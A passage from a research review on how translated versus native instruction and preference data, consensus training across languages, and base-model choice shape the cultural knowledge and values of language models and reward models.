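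Models trained on translated data could do worse because the translation is poor or because the English source lacks local knowledge. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues translated native examples into English and back. This keeps the original content but adds two rounds of translation errors. On the Chinese test, models trained on the round-trip data beat models trained on translated English examples in all ten comparisons. They infer that missing local knowledge can do more harm than faulty translation.

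The share of the loss due to content depends on the translator. With Google Translate, Qwen's score fell from 72.3 to 70.5 after the round trip and to 67.6 with English examples, so content accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 lost points. With Command R, the score fell to 68.9 and 68.4 respectively, so content accounts for only 0.5 of the 3.9 lost points. In Russian, the English examples did better than the Command R round trip for three of five models, although 423 examples is a small amount to learn from. The volunteers may also have written different kinds of exercises in different languages, so the gap may reflect more than local knowledge.

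### How translated tests can hide the harm

If a developer fine-tunes a model on fully translated data and then tests it on questions translated from English, the training data and the test share the same gaps. For example, Indian law obliges adult children to support their parents, but an American exam writer has no reason to ask about it. A model that has never seen the law mentioned loses no points, and it may even gain some if it has learned about Medicare in Hindi. Awkward translated wording doesn't lower its score either, because its training data had the same kind of wording.

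Better translation doesn't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues got nearly the same scores with a machine-translated version of the general knowledge test as with a professional translation. The Qwen model in the table, trained on native Spanish data, scored 50.3 on one and 49.6 on the other.

Their results don't all fit this explanation, though. The largest gaps appeared on the second reading test and the open-ended questions, both translated from English by people. On 50 open-ended questions originally asked in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, native data brought no advantage. If translated tests always hid the harm, these native questions should have shown the larger gaps. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models that graded the answers may themselves have learned from translated data. The case against translated tests is therefore weaker for requests for advice, where values matter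 most, than for questions with fixed answers.

### More languages in the same translated data

The same difficulty affects *English is Not All You Need*, a large study by Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026). They did 220 fine-tuning runs on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, using maths problems or requests that require calling a software tool. The training data covered one to ten languages, with translations of the same examples in each.

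Adding one language to English instruction data raised maths accuracy in that language by a median of 8.4 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 3.4 points in English and by 1.6 points in languages outside the mix. Adding more languages mostly helped Bengali and Swahili. The only decline was in the smallest model's tool calls. Each new language also brought more training examples, which may explain some of the gain.

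Dhaliwal and colleagues recommend translated data as a cheap way to improve multilingual models. This is sensible for maths, because a sum has the same answer in Swahili as in English. But they included no native data, and they tested maths with MGSM, one of the tests on which native data had shown no clear advantage.

Training on translations of the same answers teaches a model to respond alike in every language. For the question about the ageing mother, this could make answers more consistent across languages without ensuring that they suit each place. The effect isn't certain. In Choenni and colleagues' experiment with mT5, the model's answers in four languages stayed more distinct after training on parallel text in all four than after training on one language.

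### Adapting prompts to a local setting

In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) tried to repair translated prompts before a model answered them. They translated prompts from real users into 12 languages spoken in Europe, including German, Ukrainian, Basque and Welsh. Google's Gemma 3 then rewrote the prompts to sound more natural, and in some versions also to suit the local setting or be harder. The same model wrote the answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere.

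One example of the method starts with a request about Thanksgiving. A more natural German version replaces the English word with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival. A version adapted to the local setting changes the occasion to Christmas in Germany.

Making the wording more natural alone raised the score on a translated knowledge test only from 52.5 to 53.1, while local adaptation raised it to 57.9. The gain was about 7 points on questions that depend on culture and 2 on the others. This agrees with the round-trip result in Chinese, where content mattered more than wording. However, local adaptation also raised maths scores from 56.2 to 66.0. Replacing cultural references, such as Thanksgiving with Christmas, can hardly explain that gain, so the additional rewriting must have improved the prompts in some other way too.

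For the ageing mother, an adapted German prompt might mention a German type of care home and German care insurance. The question would probably still be how to persuade her to move, and what counts as typically German would depend on Gemma. Mora and colleagues wanted the prompts to match local values as well as local facts, but they tested knowledge, maths, translation and writing. They recommend that native speakers inspect samples of such data.

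### Can the text itself predict cultural performance?

Developers might want to identify good data without knowing who wrote it. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured features such as vocabulary variety, repetition and similarity of meaning in 9 to 13 datasets each for Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. They combined these features into three summary scores per language, then fine-tuned three models on each dataset. They tested the models on cultural knowledge, norms and values, partly with questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire.

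No summary score predicted performance across languages, models and tests. One of the strongest correlations, 0.73, was between the variety of wording in Japanese data and Llama's results on Hofstede's questionnaire, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.95. With roughly 260 combinations of score, model and test, about 13 would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

The researchers then selected examples from the high or low end of a score and compared them with random samples of the same size. In Arabic, examples from the high end of one score improved results in 9 of 15 comparisons, and those from the low end did so in 8. If both ends beat a random sample, the property the score measures probably doesn't explain the improvement. The clearest result was in Japanese, where the high end of another score improved results in 8 comparisons and the low end in 2.

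Masoud and colleagues included a Japanese version of Dolly as well as texts by Arabic and Japanese writers, but they did not compare translated data with native data. Theirs is the only experiment here that scores models on surveys of values, while the others measure knowledge, ability or the quality of answers. None of these experiments shows whether translated instructions make a model's values more American.

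### Dutch and Chinese data without Dutch or Chinese questions

Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, tested whether general instruction data in a language helps models with a cultural task that the data doesn't cover. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on ordinary dialogues and instructions in English, Dutch or Chinese. The models then read statements that express stereotypes and had to decide whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognize each one.

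Most models improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's score for the Netherlands rose from 0.208 to 0.310 with one Dutch dataset, and Llama's score for China rose from 0.359 to 0.404. But English data also raised Llama's score for the United States from 0.272 to 0.401, so the benefit isn't limited to languages the models had seen less of.

Before fine-tuning, the models tended to call almost every statement a recognized stereotype. Fine-tuning made them better at rejecting statements that people in a country would not recognize as stereotypes. Spliethöver and colleagues leave open whether the models drew more on cultural knowledge or whether fine-tuning weakened safety training that had made them cautious about offensive statements.

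The Dutch and Chinese data also derives from English. The Dutch datasets are translations or recreations of English ones. The Chinese dataset was developed from translated Alpaca instructions, with answers from ChatGPT, much like Bactrian-X. The improvements are therefore weak evidence of what Dutch or Chinese writers would add. A model can also recognize a stereotype from knowledge alone, without sharing the prejudice.

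### Does fine-tuning teach only format?

Some researchers argue that translation does little harm because a base model already has its knowledge and fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present an answer. On this view, a model trained on the translated advice about assisted living would learn to write polite Hindi paragraphs with practical tips, but would pick up almost none of the American assumptions.

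One of Chen and colleagues' experiments offers some support. When they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its original value, Qwen scored about 72 on the Chinese test with both native and translated data, and Llama 2 and Gemma improved on the Russian reading test. But Qwen's score on the Russian test with native data fell from 37.0 to 22.4. Translated data can become harmless simply because the model learns less from any data.

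The argument also depends on what counts as format. Fine-tuning on WildChat made Llama much more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration. This changes the stance users see, even if one calls it a habit of presentation. Telling every user that the decision belongs to the parent, or recommending a counsellor before an uncle, could be a habit of the same kind. If such habits count as format, fine-tuning that teaches only format could still pass on values; otherwise, the WildChat result shows that fine-tuning teaches more than format. These habits affect answers to questions with no correct answer, such as where an ageing mother should live, so tests of maths and general knowledge can't reveal them.

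## Preference data in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese: translated or native

A model can also learn a habit, such as recommending a counsellor before an uncle, from preference data if the judges prefer answers that show it. When developers translate this data, they translate the prompt and both answers but keep the original choice between them, made by a judge who read only the English.

### How a verdict could reverse

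Suppose a user writes, "My father expects me to take over his shop, but I've accepted a job in another city. How do I tell him?" One answer advises telling him tonight, plainly and without apologizing. The other advises speaking to an uncle first, and going to the father only with a plan for who will run the shop. In this invented case, 80% of American judges prefer the first answer, but only 30% of Japanese judges reading the answers in Japanese do.

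If a share p of judges prefers the plain answer, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a reward model matching their verdicts must give it a lead of

r(plain) − r(indirect) = log( p / (1 − p) )

The plain answer leads by log 4, or about 1.39 points, under the American verdicts and trails by about 0.85 under the Japanese ones. If a developer trains a Japanese reward model on the translated pair, the model learns to favor the plain answer by the American margin, and more translated pairs of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

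A reversal wouldn't prove that the two groups hold different values, because the translation may have changed the tone. Advice that is plain but kind in English can sound curt in Japanese if the translator picks blunt verb forms, and an American who reads Japanese might then reject it too. Tests of reward models have found preferences that reverse in translation, and those reversals could also come from the wording. Judgments about arithmetic and facts should stay the same after translation. Judgments about manners or duty may be a small minority, since most preference pairs in Bhatia and colleagues' study had a very small value gap.

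### From Okapi to answers written in each language

Okapi's developers used translation in both directions. They had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English instructions into 26 languages and set part of them aside for preference data, according to their paper, *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* reports that this part comes to 42,000 comparisons per language. The models in training wrote answers in each language, and ChatGPT then translated the instructions and answers into English and ranked the answers.

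In Okapi, the judge assessed these answers only after translation had removed some of what a native reader would notice. For example, Japanese verb endings show how polite a speaker is being, and English has no equivalent. The judge could therefore prefer a Japanese answer that addresses a grieving widow too casually if its English translation reads well.

Okapi's models did worse than multilingual models with no preference training. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) suspected that the heavy use of translation was to blame. They still translated their prompts into 22 languages, starting from about 50,000 English ones from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chatbot conversations. But they used two models to get the answers. Command, which works mainly in English, answered the English prompt, and the researchers machine-translated its answer. Command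 R+, which Cohere built for multilingual use, answered directly in each language. Cohere's reward model then picked the better answer.

The translated answer lost 91% of the time, so a rule that always rejected the translation would have matched 91% of the verdicts. Dang and colleagues wanted to steer the model away from *translationese*, the wording that marks a text as a translation, and they acknowledge that the ranking mostly labels which answer was translated. A model can learn little about values from such pairs. If one model had advised tact about the shop and the other plain speaking, Command R+'s answer would probably have beaten Command's, whichever advice it gave.

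Translationese may not explain the whole 91%, because Command is also the weaker model in most of these languages. The English pairs are a check on this, since neither answer is a translation. If Command lost almost as often in English, its weakness would be the main reason for the 91%.

The researchers used the pairs to train Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that covers 23 languages. They compared DPO with RLOO, which, like PPO, learns from answers the model writes during training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained model's answers against the original's. After RLOO training in English alone, the new answers in the other 22 languages won 7.3 percentage points more often than they lost. After training in five languages, the margin in the remaining 18 was 19.4 points.

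Training a model on preferences in a few languages evidently affects its answers in many others. A preference for plain speaking could presumably spread this way too, but this experiment can't show whether it does, because the test questions deliberately avoided cultural and geographic references and the judge assessed general quality.

### How CARE collected native judgements

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) presents a preference dataset about culture, with 1,718 questions in Chinese, 910 in Japanese and 862 in Arabic. Almost two thirds of the questions are about Chinese, Japanese or Arab culture, and most of the rest are about other cultures, such as American or German. Native speakers rated about 31,700 answers.

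Many of the questions come from existing instruction data, including the Aya collection, from which native speakers picked those about culture. The team translated a smaller number by hand from English-language collections about culture. These sources contained little about manners or everyday life, so native speakers who had lived abroad searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and wrote about 650 new questions. One question in the dataset asks whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names.

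Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated answers from nine models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students, and the Japanese annotators were employed graduates who had spent time abroad. As a check, nine more people each rated the answers to 75 questions. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But only three people rated the Arabic answers, including the one who did the check, which is too few to represent Arabic speakers from Morocco to Oman.

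Guo and colleagues describe the ratings as measuring how culturally appropriate an answer is, but their written instructions are narrower. Annotators had to consider accuracy, relevance and level of detail, rely on a reference answer, and score any answer with wrong information below 6. These criteria suit a question about first names in China, which has a more or less correct answer. Using the same reference also helps explain why the annotators agreed so closely.

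CARE excludes highly controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. Its "opinion" category includes questions like whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. CARE therefore covers what people in a culture mostly agree on, whereas Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from several countries, is designed to capture disagreement. An answer about the father's shop would be hard to rate under CARE's instructions, because no reference answer could settle what the son should do.

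### Results against other preference data

Guo and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-rated answers to a question. They then tested the models on 150 separate questions per culture, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference.

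They also trained the same models on three general preference datasets. Two, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, were machine-translated from English and had no human judgments. In OpenOrca, GPT-4's answers were simply assumed to be better than Llama's. The third, HelpSteer3, has prompts originally written in Chinese or Japanese and human judgments. A fourth comparison used a method called MAPO with CARE's questions but not its human judgments. The table gives scores averaged over the four models, all trained with DPO.

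| Preference data | Source of verdicts | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.27 | 3.84 | 3.46 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | GPT-4 | 5.35 | 4.18 | – |
| OpenOrca, translated | Assumed | 5.11 | 3.99 | 3.25 |
| HelpSteer3, native | People | 5.03 | – | 3.42 |
| CARE questions with MAPO | Translation model | 5.58 | 4.25 | 3.55 |
| CARE | Native speakers | 5.75 | 4.29 | 3.68 |

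CARE has the highest average in all three languages, but it adds only 0.2 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The largest single gain was in Chinese, where Llama rose from 3.78 to 4.89. Mistral hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese. In Arabic, translated UltraFeedback produced three quarters of CARE's gain, although no Arabic speaker had judged any of the UltraFeedback data.

The choice of training algorithm can matter more than the choice between CARE and UltraFeedback. Gemma scored 6.39 in Arabic when trained on CARE with KTO, 5.85 when trained on CARE with DPO, and 5.77 when trained on UltraFeedback with DPO.

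Guo and colleagues emphasize that CARE beat general datasets that had 3 to 17 times as many pairs. This is true of the translated data in Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese versions of UltraFeedback and OpenOrca were at most about a third larger than CARE's Chinese training set. HelpSteer3 was smaller than CARE in both of its languages.

### Native judges, cultural questions or better answers

Any of several differences between CARE and the translated datasets could explain the higher scores. Native speakers judged CARE's answers, its questions concern culture, and many of its preferred answers probably come from the larger of the nine models.

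In HelpSteer3, models trained on native data scored slightly lower on average than models with no further training, which shows that native data does not automatically help. The test is weak, though, because the data included only about 1,100 pairs in Chinese and 200 in Japanese.

The MAPO result suggests that CARE's questions matter a great deal. With MAPO, the model writes its own answers to these questions, and a translation model measures how well they match its answers in a dominant language such as English. The closest matches become the preferred answers. MAPO uses no judgments from native speakers, yet it achieved nearly two thirds of CARE's average gain in Chinese, more than nine tenths in Arabic and two fifths in Japanese. For Llama, it beat training on native speakers' judgments in Arabic and Japanese.

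Matching another language improves answers about Arab culture, possibly because MAPO helps a model use in Arabic what it already knows in English. Naous and Xu found that models recognize Arab dishes and towns more reliably in English than in Arabic. An improvement of this kind would be a gain in knowledge and would not show whose values the model expresses.

Better answers could account for the rest of CARE's lead. MAPO used answers from the small models themselves, while CARE's pairs could include answers from models as large as GPT-4o. But good answers alone aren't enough. Fine-tuning Qwen to imitate CARE's reference answers lowered its Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40. Some of these references are only a sentence long, and GPT-4o gave detailed answers higher scores, so Qwen may have lost points by learning to give short answers.

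Another experiment changed which culture the questions were about but kept the language and the native judges the same. Llama learned less about Chinese or Arab culture from pairs about foreign cultures than from the same number of pairs about that culture, as expected if the subject of the questions matters. An equal mixture of the two worked best, which is harder to explain by subject alone.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having native speakers judge the answers. To measure that, native speakers and English speakers reading translations would have to judge the same nine answers to the same questions. The results might be similar on CARE's questions. When GPT-4o had a reference answer, its ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators, so it would often have chosen the same best and worst answers. Most of the local knowledge may therefore lie in the reference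 answers, which native speakers wrote or checked. The judge's own background should matter more where no reference answer can exist, as with the father's shop.

Preference training of this kind also added much less than training on more text in the language. Llama 3.1 scored 2.63 on Japanese culture before training on CARE and 3.11 after. Another team's version, further pretrained and instruction-tuned on Japanese text, scored 5.69 before CARE and 6.01 after. This fits Takase and Honda's finding that models learn about Japan mainly from Japanese text.

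### Training towards a consensus across languages

Developers can also use preference optimization to make a model's answers more alike across languages. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) begin with the example of a model that has been told its user is British. When the user asks an ambiguous question about literature, the model names Shakespeare if the question is in English and Cervantes if it is in Spanish. They regard this as a failure to follow instructions, because the language of the question has overridden what the user said about themselves.

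The C-3PO method needs no human judges. It uses everyday questions with several possible answers from BLEnD, a benchmark that links each answer to a country, and removes the country names from the questions. A model then answers each question in eight languages. The answer it gives in the most languages becomes the preferred one, as long as it gives that answer in at least two languages and no other answer ties with it.

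Suppose the question is which sport is most popular, and the model's answer is football in five languages, basketball in two and baseball in one. The researchers make football the preferred answer in all eight. In the three languages where the model gave a different answer, that answer becomes the rejected one. In the other five, they pick the rejected answer at random from the remaining options. They drop some questions to spread the corrections more evenly among the languages, then train the model on the pairs with DPO.

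They measure consistency with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters, treating each language as a rater:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of language pairs in which the model gives the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, which is about 0.25 here. An invalid answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer. The table shows each model before and after training. The middle column shows how often the model's answer matched the country of the nationality stated in the prompt, and the last column shows its accuracy on BLEnD's own questions about the eight countries in the training data.

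| Model | Consistency (κ) | Match with stated nationality | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

All three models became more consistent. For Llama, the share of language pairs in agreement rose from roughly 56% to 61%. Consistency also rose in 29 of 30 comparisons when the models answered the test questions freely, although only 12 of these gains were statistically significant.

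As Llama became more consistent, it lost cultural knowledge and its answers matched the user's nationality less often. Resck and colleagues recovered most of both losses with a softer consensus. This version adds up the probabilities the model gives each option across languages rather than counting votes, gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident, and skips questions where the top two options are close. Llama's answers then matched the stated nationality 48.2% of the time, and it scored 67.9% on cultural knowledge, with no significant change in consistency.

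A vote among languages isn't culturally neutral either. Answers linked to the United States made up 13.6% of Gemma's original answers but 17.3% of the consensus answers it trained on. Qwen and Llama showed the same shift toward American answers. The shift didn't carry over to the trained models' answers, where the share linked to any one country changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Still, if a model already gives American answers in several languages, a vote can make those answers the training target for all the other languages.

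C-3PO and CARE both concern everyday culture, so neither experiment shows how its method would affect moral advice. In the case of the father's shop, if the model recommended plain speaking in most languages, C-3PO would train it to do the same in Japanese. A dataset like CARE would instead contain Japanese speakers' own verdicts on the case, in place of reference answers.

### Choosing between consistency and local fit

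Consistent answers across languages are most useful to people who use more than one. A Korean student in Athens who switches from Korean to Greek has good reason to expect the same advice about what she owes her parents, and she loses little by getting it if the model has information about her background. But when someone writes in Korean and reveals nothing else, the language may be the only clue to their setting, and giving the same answer in every language ignores that clue.

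Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where a user's stated identity makes clear which culture's answer to expect. They agree that adapting to the language is often appropriate when the user hasn't stated one. But C-3PO's training questions don't state an identity, so it trains the model to answer consistently across languages in the situation where they don't argue for it, and relies on that consistency carrying over to users who have described themselves. They also warn that someone could replace the consensus with a chosen target and impose one culture's answers on every language.

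Local fit gives the anonymous Korean user a more sensible default, but it uses language as a stand-in for culture, which fails the student in Athens. It can also fail people at home. The shopkeeper's son may want advice that most of his neighbours would reject, and training towards the majority view makes the model less likely to offer it. Native judgements also cost money in every new language (CARE paid its annotators $18 an hour), while a model's own consensus is almost free to collect.

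Consistency across languages conflicts with fit to a population because the language of a question is supposed to indicate which population the answer should fit. If the user states a nationality, a developer could prefer the answer that people of that nationality give, whatever the language. A user from Mexico would get the Mexican answer in both Spanish and Korean, which would improve both consistency and fit. BLEnD's country labels would make such preference pairs easy to build for questions about snacks and sports. For the question about the father's shop, someone would first have to ask Mexicans which advice they prefer, and they might not agree.

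## Reward models built on different base models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its last layer, which gives every token a probability, with one that gives a whole answer a single score, then train the model on preference pairs. If two reward models learn from the same pairs but start from different language models, differences between annotators can't explain a systematic difference between the models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found such a difference between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma.

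### Freedom and love

The researchers pose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. This lets them find the highest-scoring one-token answer without guessing candidates. In earlier work, some of them had noticed that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

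To measure this more systematically, Christian and colleagues used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One, the Big Two dictionary, contains words for *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and for *communion*, the forming of relationships (love, friends, family). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how ten leading reward models ranked the words in each group. Four of the models were based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3.

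Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing". The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", which suggests that the rankings reflect approval and not just how common the words are. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. So Llama-based models also favour love and friendship, but less exclusively.

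The results for the other list are harder to interpret because only care words showed a clear reversal between the two questions. For both questions, Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher. A model that ranks "obedience" highly as both the best and the worst thing may be scoring the word highly regardless of the question.

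Size could also have affected this comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### The same difference in the base models

Christian and colleagues next compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama again leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

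They also used a mathematical link between language models and rewards. If developers train a model π₀ to maximize a reward r, with a penalty of weight β for drifting away from π₀, the ideal result is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Solving for r gives β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Any two language models can serve as π and π₀, so one can treat Llama as a further-trained Gemma and work out which answers that hypothetical training would have rewarded.

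The raw logarithm exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a token's probability is one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama, the log ratio is 6.9. For a word that rises from 10% to 60%, it is only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the token's average probability in the two models, p in Gemma and q in Llama:

score(y) = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

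The common word now scores 0.63 and the rare token almost zero. When the researchers applied this formula to the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" came first among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so a difference in size between the two families is unlikely to explain the result. The gap generally grew with model size.

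### How much preference data it takes

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of the same two small models and used identical settings and data. One experiment used Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Words such as "choice" moved up in the Gemma-based model's ratings, while "families" and "marriages" moved up in the Llama-based model's.

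Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

That figure may not hold for other models or methods. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method meant to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the parameters might close the gap with fewer pairs.

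The content of the preference pairs may matter as much as their number. Bhatia and colleagues needed fewer than 10,000 pairs with opposing stances to reverse a language model's stance on abortion, while 100,000 ordinary pairs may include few about freedom or love. Nobody has tried using such targeted pairs to change the differences that reward models inherit from their base models.

It is also uncertain how much of the difference would carry over to a chatbot trained with these reward models. Christian and colleagues expect it to, but they didn't train any. In Ryan and colleagues' study, the chatbot Starling picked up hardly any of its reward model's ranking of countries.

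This study compares model families using 54 questions, all in English, so it doesn't compare languages. English probably dominates the training data of all three families. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama has the highest share of English, and Llama is the family that favours freedom. But Qwen leans further towards communion than Gemma does, even though its estimated English share is slightly higher. Comparing only three families, which differ in many other ways, can't show whether the language mix is responsible for their preferences.

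### Scoring other languages with English preferences

Because most preference data is in English, developers often use a reward model trained on English pairs to score answers in other languages. This works fairly well for general quality. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), a reward model trained in one language improved a model's summaries and conversations in another. Human judges usually preferred the model's new answers to the ones it gave before it was trained with that reward model. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports that reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average than those trained in the target language.

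*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Reward models trained on English discussions of law and science were tested on pairs of answers machine-translated into Korean, Thai or Chinese. They picked the better answer 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preferences come from Reddit votes, which are a noisy measure of quality in any language, so poor transfer may not be the only reason for the low scores.

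For *M-RewardBench*, an early broad test, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,870 English examples, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, into 23 languages. They tested about two dozen models, which newer ones have since replaced. Some were chatbots prompted to pick the better answer, and these did only 3% worse on average than in English. The other types, including ordinary reward models that output a score, did more than 8% worse. Accuracy fell least on reasoning tasks. No model's choices in English matched its choices in every other language.

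The labels in this benchmark come from English, so a reward model gets a perfect score by reproducing the English labels in 23 languages. A model that had learned what Japanese speakers think of, for example, a son who won't take over his father's shop would lose points wherever their views differ from Americans'.

Gureja and colleagues mention *preference inversion*, in which the better answer in English becomes the worse one in another language. Their Indonesian examples all involve refusals. In one, the user asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. The answer marked as better is a refusal to discuss it, and the other warns of serious complications and even death. Many English speakers would also prefer the warning, so this example is weak evidence of a cultural difference. The researchers also describe the disagreements inconsistently, in one place as between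 the English label and an Indonesian speaker, and in another as between a reward model and the speaker.

They attribute most of the disagreements between native speakers and the English labels to annotation errors, usually cases where a speaker chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. After they filtered the data and discussed such cases with the annotators, agreement with the labels rose to 94% in Hindi, 95% in Indonesian and 98% in Spanish. Real inversions therefore appear to be rare in this data. But how much risk justifies a refusal is a question of values, and treating the speakers' choices as errors assumes that the English label is right.

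Preference optimization can magnify a preference carried over from another language. In the invented case of the father's shop, the American verdicts gave the plain answer a lead of about 1.39 points. If a reward model carries this lead over to Japanese, and a chatbot starts out equally likely to give the plain and the indirect answer, the ideal result of training is odds of exp(1.39 / β) in favour of the plain answer. With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the American judges. With β = 0.1, they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1, and even a lead of 0.2 points would produce odds of about 7 to 1. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal result, but a modest majority among American judges could still become a near-uniform answer for Japanese users.

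*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes translating answers into English before scoring them, rather than scoring them directly in each language, so that the reward model works in the language it handles best. As in Okapi, though, translation can hide an answer's tone, and the scores still reflect English preferences.

### Testing reward models on culture

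Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark called CARB to test whether reward models recognize culturally appropriate answers. It has 8,576 questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language use, including idioms. For each question, the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

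The researchers produced the right answers on cultural topics by giving strong language models reference material about the relevant culture, and the wrong answers by giving them material about a different one. The value questions come from the World Values Survey, translated by GPT-4o.

The best model, a large Qwen 3 chatbot acting as a judge, was right 76.5% of the time, while the best ordinary reward model was right 73.0% of the time. Seven of the top ten models were chatbots, but an ordinary reward model based on Llama came first in English. Values were the hardest of the four areas, and accuracy on them varied greatly between cultures. The value questions test whether a model can match an answer to a country's reported opinions, but not which advice it would reward when a user mentions no country.

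The human check on the answers is also weaker than it first appears. Students reviewed samples using source documents and back-translations. Zhang and colleagues report over 80% agreement in the main text, but the detailed figures are 72% for the right answers and 81% for the wrong ones.

CARB reportedly predicts the effect of a reward model on a chatbot much better than M-RewardBench does. In the published experiment, the same chatbot was trained with each of 17 reward models and tested on its cultural knowledge. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. However, one of the 17 entries has the same name as another and an M-RewardBench score of 31.0, far below the next lowest, 59.9. Without that entry, M-RewardBench explains about 35% of the variation on BLEnD, one of the two tests, instead of about 2%. CARB is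 still the better predictor, but by less than the published figures suggest.

Zhang and colleagues used cultural examples to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model to write down cultural criteria before choosing an answer, which raised its score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions from 62.6% to 78.8%. An existing method reached 75.5% with the same training data, so the data probably accounts for most of the gain. That data included native speakers' ratings from CARE, but also examples left over from building CARB, so the model may partly have learned what CARB's right answers look like.

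### Does the main pretraining language matter?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give the same answer the same score in different languages. They took 100 questions per language from the section on everyday cultural knowledge, left each question in its original language and translated the answer into the others. If Δ is the difference between the score of a translated answer and that of the answer in the question's own language, the consistency is

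e^(−k|Δ|)

where the constant k sets how quickly consistency falls as the scores move apart. Equal scores give 1, and with k = 1 a difference of 0.7 points gives about 0.5.

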